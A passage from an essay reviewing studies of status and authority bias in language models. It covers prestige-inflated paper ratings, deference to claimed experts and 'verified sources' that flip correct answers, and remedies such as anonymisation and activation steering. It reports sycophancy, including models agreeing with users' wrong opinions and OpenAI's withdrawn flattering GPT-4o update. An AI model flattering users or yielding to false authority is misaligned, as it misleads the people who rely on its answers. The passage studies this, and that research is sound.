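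*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with economics papers. Versions of GPT, Gemma and LLaMA rated the same papers higher under the name of a top male economist or an elite institution than when they were anonymous. Yet the models could tell papers in better journals from papers in weaker ones without seeing any names, so they were using status alongside some ability to judge the work.

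People can show a much stronger bias towards famous authors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), who asked reviewers to judge a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Reviewers recommended rejection 22.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the laureate's name and 65.4 per cent when they saw only his co-author's. Howell and colleagues found nothing close to this gap with GPT-4o-mini, but the papers they tested were all good enough for a leading journal, so the author's name had less room to change the decision.

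A model that is unsure how good a paper's text is can reasonably use the university's prestige as a clue, like the inattentive observer in the numerical example. Howell and colleagues are therefore too quick to argue that prestige gives the model no new information about a paper when the text is identical. Researchers could test whether the model's preference comes only from uncertainty by giving it reliable evidence of a paper's quality, such as several successful replications. If so, the preference should nearly disappear, unlike people's bias towards richer clothes, which persisted.

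The models may also be imitating what people write about famous universities. Howell and colleagues asked a related model to invent CVs for the same authors, and it gave tenure far more often to those at prestigious universities, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive ones. A researcher could invent a university, train a model on text that praises it without describing its research, and test whether the model scored papers attributed to that university higher. If it did, reputation alone would be enough to produce the bias. The model would be making the mistake Smith described in judges, but not for the reason he gave, which was sympathy with the imagined happiness of the rich and great.

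All three studies used older models, and the status they varied was academic. They did not test wealth, which was Smith's main example.

### Professors, physicians and verified sources

If models give too much weight to status, they should also defer more often to a user who claims to be an expert. The evidence is mixed. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7 per cent of the time on average, but the user's claimed level of expertise (beginner, intermediate or advanced) changed the rate by no more than 4.4 per cent in any model.

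*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) attributes this near-null result to the earlier experiment's descriptions of people, which mentioned their skill but gave them no recognised rank. The users also described themselves, and anybody can claim to be an expert. The later paper argues that models defer more when a prompt reports the opinion of someone with a recognised rank, such as a board-certified physician. If models respond to titles more than to skill, that would closely fit Smith's account. But the two experiments differed in both the description and the speaker, so a cleaner test would describe a doctor's ability in the same way with and without her title, both as her own claim and as someone else's report.

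Other experiments do find that expertise influences models. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that models follow an endorsement more often as the endorser's stated expertise rises, whether the endorsed answer is right or wrong, and become more confident when an expert misleads them. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), models were generally more likely to change their answers for a user who claimed expertise, but uncertainty explained part of this. For GPT-5.4, claimed expertise changed how the model's tendency to yield increased with its uncertainty, but did not raise its underlying tendency to agree.

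The largest effects come from sources that sound official. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models they tested, the note changed 45 to 88 per cent of the answers that had been correct. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, was no more likely to give the wrong answer with the note than without it. A user's claim to be an expert had less effect on most models. On one set of 512 questions, GPT-OSS favoured the wrong answer 75 per cent of the time when a verified source endorsed it and 25 per cent when a self-described expert did.

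This behavior is hard to explain as approval-seeking. A user can give a thumbs-up and a verified source in a prompt can't, so a purely approval-seeking model should follow the user. The behavior fits Smith's disinterested admirer better. But a much simpler explanation is that verified sources are usually right, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing has learned to rely on them.

Results from Yao and colleagues' base models support this explanation. Even before any training on approval, a professor's statement moved these models more than a statement from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". This order usually held after later training. But much of the professor's influence had nothing to do with his title, since mentioning an answer without recommending it had between half and all of his effect. A user who insisted on an answer also moved the models more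 than the professor did.

Smith's claim requires deference beyond what the evidence supports. Researchers could test for this by describing to a model a professor who has been wrong on nine of the last ten similar questions and a hospital porter who has been right on nine. A model that weighed only reliability would follow the porter. If it still leaned towards the professor, it would be giving weight to his rank.

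### What has reduced the effects

Removing authors' names is the most dependable remedy for status bias in reviews. Howell and colleagues recommend it because a program can delete an author's university every time, and because other research has found that instructions to be fair give superficial or unstable results. With the names removed, GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, because drafts and press coverage had entered its training data. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this.

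Removing a source's title from a prompt makes less sense, because a doctor's opinion often deserves more weight. Kumar and Chopra instead changed the models' internal activity. They found a pattern that distinguished prompts with an endorsement from prompts without one, and subtracted it while the model ran. In Qwen3.5, agreement with a wrong source fell from 42.7 to 5.2 per cent. The reduction was smaller in three other families of models, for instance from 83.4 to 64.0 per cent in OLMo-3.1, and the method hardly worked on Gemma-4. Subtracting a pattern fitted to agreement with users reduced agreement with sources much less, so a developer who stops a model from flattering its users may leave it just as likely to accept claims on an official-looking web page.

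Different training can reduce sycophancy. Kumar and Chopra cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on artificial examples did so. They also cite work in which models agreed less when people asked a question instead of making an assertion. Yao and colleagues found that the released version of Qwen2.5 still changed nearly all its least certain answers when a user named an alternative, but only about a quarter of its most certain ones. Yao and colleagues could not say which part of its training was responsible.

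OpenAI changed both how it trains its models and how it decides what to release. In its first statement on the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the figures looked good. This gives more say to people who, like the neighbours and equals Smith describes, have spent time with what they are judging and know what to look for. OpenAI still has to decide which testers to believe, which is harder.

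None of these remedies has been shown to make a model a better judge. Kumar and Chopra found no loss of accuracy on two standard tests after they weakened deference to sources, but the tests were small enough to miss a loss of several percentage points. They also did not check whether the altered models could still learn from a source that was right, which matters because a model that ignored every professor would pass a test in which all the professors were mistaken.
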